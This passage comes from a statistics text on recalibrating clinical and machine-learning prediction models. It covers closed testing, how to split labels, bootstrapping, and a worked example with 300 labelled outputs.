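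In one example, the original model predicted whether a prostate cancer was indolent. The cancer was indolent in 20% of the patients used to develop the model and in 136 (49%) of the 278 men in the new sample, who came from a screening programme. The first test gave a statistic of 326 on 8 degrees of freedom, so the model clearly needed a correction. The second gave 7.3 on 7 degrees of freedom (p = 0.40), so the procedure changed only the intercept. A full refit was also significantly better than the original, but it overfitted. Vergouwe and colleagues estimated its calibration slope on new patients at 0.86, which means its predictions would be too extreme.

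If a classifier's internals are inaccessible, the largest calibration map that the labels can support can replace the full refit. With Platt scaling on logits, there are two tests, the first with 2 degrees of freedom and the second with 1. With quadratic scaling or beta calibration, there are three tests, with 3, 2 and 1 degrees of freedom. The procedure doesn't extend to isotonic regression or binning, because the chi-square reference distribution doesn't apply to them.

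With a 5% threshold, the procedure often misses corrections that would help. Correcting the intercept reduces the expected error whenever the true shift is larger than one standard error, but a shift of one standard error is significant at the 5% level only about 17% of the time. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the scores are calibrated, and a penalised map may be a better choice when the result is close to the threshold. Vergouwe and colleagues suggest shrinking the coefficients when the procedure selects a full refit.

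The choice also depends on how often the user runs the procedure. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, by Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, applied the procedure to a model of survival after lung transplants. When run quarterly, it left the model unchanged 12 times out of 24. When run yearly, with about four times as much new data each time, it did so twice out of six. More data makes real changes easier to detect, but a longer interval also gives the model more time to drift.

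For outcomes with more than two categories, van Hoorde, Vergouwe and colleagues preferred recalibration and found redeveloping the model unstable (*Simple dichotomous updating methods improved the validity of polytomous prediction models*, 2013). Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues proposed a closed testing procedure for such models (*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, 2017).

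### Dividing the labels

A team that trains its own model on a small dataset should usually use cross-fitting instead of a fixed calibration set. With `ensemble=False`, scikit-learn fits one map to the pooled folds instead of a separate map to each. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that strong models seldom gained from recalibration, and they suggest that improving the base model or collecting more data might help more.

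Someone whose classifier is already trained only has to divide the labels between fitting the recalibration map and testing it. With a few hundred labels, they should fit the final map on all of them and use cross-validation as a rough check. A separate test set of 100 would leave fewer labels for fitting and still be too small to show whether the map worked.

When several thousand labels are available, most should go to the test set. Suppose there are 5,000 and the map is a Platt curve. Fitting it to 1,000 labels limits its variance to about 0.0005, and another 1,000 would reduce that by only 0.00025. Reliably detecting the benefit of correcting an error of 0.05 takes about 3,100 test cases, so 1,000 for the map and 4,000 for testing is a reasonable split. A nonparametric map would need a larger share of the labels.

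A team should choose the map without using the test set. It can use closed testing or cross-validation on the calibration set instead. If it compares five maps on the test set and reports the best score, that score will, on average, overstate how well the chosen map performs on new data.

### Labels from the target population

A small calibration set from the population where the model will be used can be better than a large one from elsewhere. More labels from elsewhere reduce the variance but don't correct for the difference between the populations. Local labels are better for estimating the intercept once the variance of the local estimate is smaller than the squared difference between the two populations' intercepts, even if labels from elsewhere are unlimited.

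The number of labels needed differs greatly between two clinical examples from Vergouwe and colleagues. The intercept of their prostate model was off by 2.58 in log odds, which is a factor of 13 in the odds. Ten local patients, five with each outcome, would give an estimate of the correction with a variance of about 0.4, far below the squared error of 2.58² = 6.7. Their model for serious bacterial infections in children was off by only 0.18 when they tested it on later patients at the same hospital. At an infection rate of 11%, they would need at least 35 infections, or about 315 children, for correcting that shift to do more good than harm on average.

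A local event rate that differs from the rate in the model's development data is not itself a reason to recalibrate. In another of their examples, 34% of patients with brain injuries died, compared with 24% in the development data, but the intercept was off by only 0.01 because the model's risk factors accounted for the higher death rate. It is more useful to compare the local event rate with the model's average prediction for the same cases.

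The two sources can also be combined by using the large dataset to set the slope, which is harder to estimate, and the local labels to set the intercept. This works if the populations differ mainly in their overall risk. The prostate model is an example, since its slope in the new population was 1.01.

### Bootstrapping the fitted map

A bootstrap shows how much a calibration map might have changed with a different calibration set:

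1. Draw n cases at random from the n calibration cases, with replacement.
2. Repeat the whole fitting procedure on them, including any test that chooses between maps.
3. Record the corrected probability at the scores that matter for decisions.
4. Do this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results at each score.

If several cases come from the same patient or document, the first step should draw whole patients or documents. Otherwise, the bootstrap treats related labels as independent and makes the calibration map look more stable than it is.

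The bootstrap doesn't reveal when a curve has the wrong shape, because every refitted curve has the same restriction. It also fails where a low-scoring block of the calibration set contains no errors. No resample can add an error to that block, so the isotonic map gives 0 every time. The spread at that score is zero, even though the estimate is unreliable.

Before collecting labels, a user can simulate them to see how much the calibration curve might vary. Riley and colleagues suggest generating 100 or 200 datasets of the planned size from a model assumed to be correct, and plotting all the calibration curves together. In the covid-19 example, the spread between curves at a given score was typically 0.20 to 0.25 in probability with 233 patients (100 events), 0.15 to 0.20 with 466, and 0.05 to 0.15 with 949. If the decision depends on telling 20% from 30%, the two smaller samples are too small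 to estimate a flexible curve.

### A case with 300 labels and 40 errors

Suppose a developer has a finished model that states a probability of error for each of its outputs. Reviewers label a random sample of 300 outputs from current use and find 40 errors. To keep the arithmetic simple, the stated probabilities are close to one of three values:

| Stated probability of error | Outputs | Expected errors | Observed errors |
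|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 17% | 100 | 17 | 25 |

The model's probabilities imply 24 errors, but 40 occurred, so the ratio of observed to expected errors (O/E) is 40/24 = 1.67. The formula from Riley and colleagues gives a 95% interval from 1.25 to 2.22. The whole interval is above 1, so the stated probabilities are clearly too low on average and need correcting.

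With 40 cases in the rarer class, the decision table allows up to two parameters. Fitting Platt scaling on logits gives a slope of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.20. In closed testing, Platt scaling fits significantly better than the unchanged scores (a statistic of 11.5 on 2 degrees of freedom, p = 0.003) but not significantly better than a new intercept alone (0.94 on 1 degree of freedom, p = 0.33), so the developer changes only the intercept. This multiplies the predicted odds of an error by 1.85.

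The next table compares the two corrections. The 95% ranges come from the variance formula for fitted curves, and bootstrapping each correction should give similar ranges.

| Stated probability of error | Intercept only | Intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6% (2.6% to 5.1%) | 5% (2.5% to 9.6%) |
| 5% | 9% (6% to 12%) | 10% (7% to 15%) |
| 17% | 27% (21% to 35%) | 25% (18% to 34%) |
| 50% | 65% (57% to 72%) | 54% (31% to 76%) |

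The two maps nearly agree where there are labels but disagree at 50%, where there are none. The two-parameter map's range there is wide because the data provide little information about such outputs. The intercept-only map's range is narrower because that map assumes a slope of exactly 1. Neither figure at 50% is reliable unless the developer labels some outputs with high stated probabilities.

The fitted slope is one standard error below 1, so it is close to the point where correcting it would help. A developer who has seen overconfidence in similar models could reasonably set the slope to 0.9, halfway between the fitted value and 1, and refit the intercept.

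A histogram with three bins would give estimates of 5%, 10% and 25%. The lowest is based on only five errors, and its exact 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The histogram would also give 25% to both an output with a stated probability of 17% and one with 50%. Isotonic regression has the same weakness at high scores, and with continuous scores it would probably give some low-scoring outputs a probability of 0.

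The developer uses all 300 labels to fit the map. If the new intercept is right, it lowers the Brier score by 0.0043, but even with 300 fresh outputs, the estimate of that gain would have a standard error of 0.0032. The O/E ratio is a more sensitive check here because it measures one specific error. The developer can recalculate it on later outputs, using the corrected probabilities, to see whether the correction is still accurate.

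Collecting more labels would mainly help with the slope. Halving its standard error to 0.10 would take about 1,200 labels in total, with about 160 errors. If the errors kept the same proportions, the slope would still be 0.80, two standard errors below 1. Closed testing would still choose the intercept-only map, because the test statistic would be about 3.76, just below the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level.
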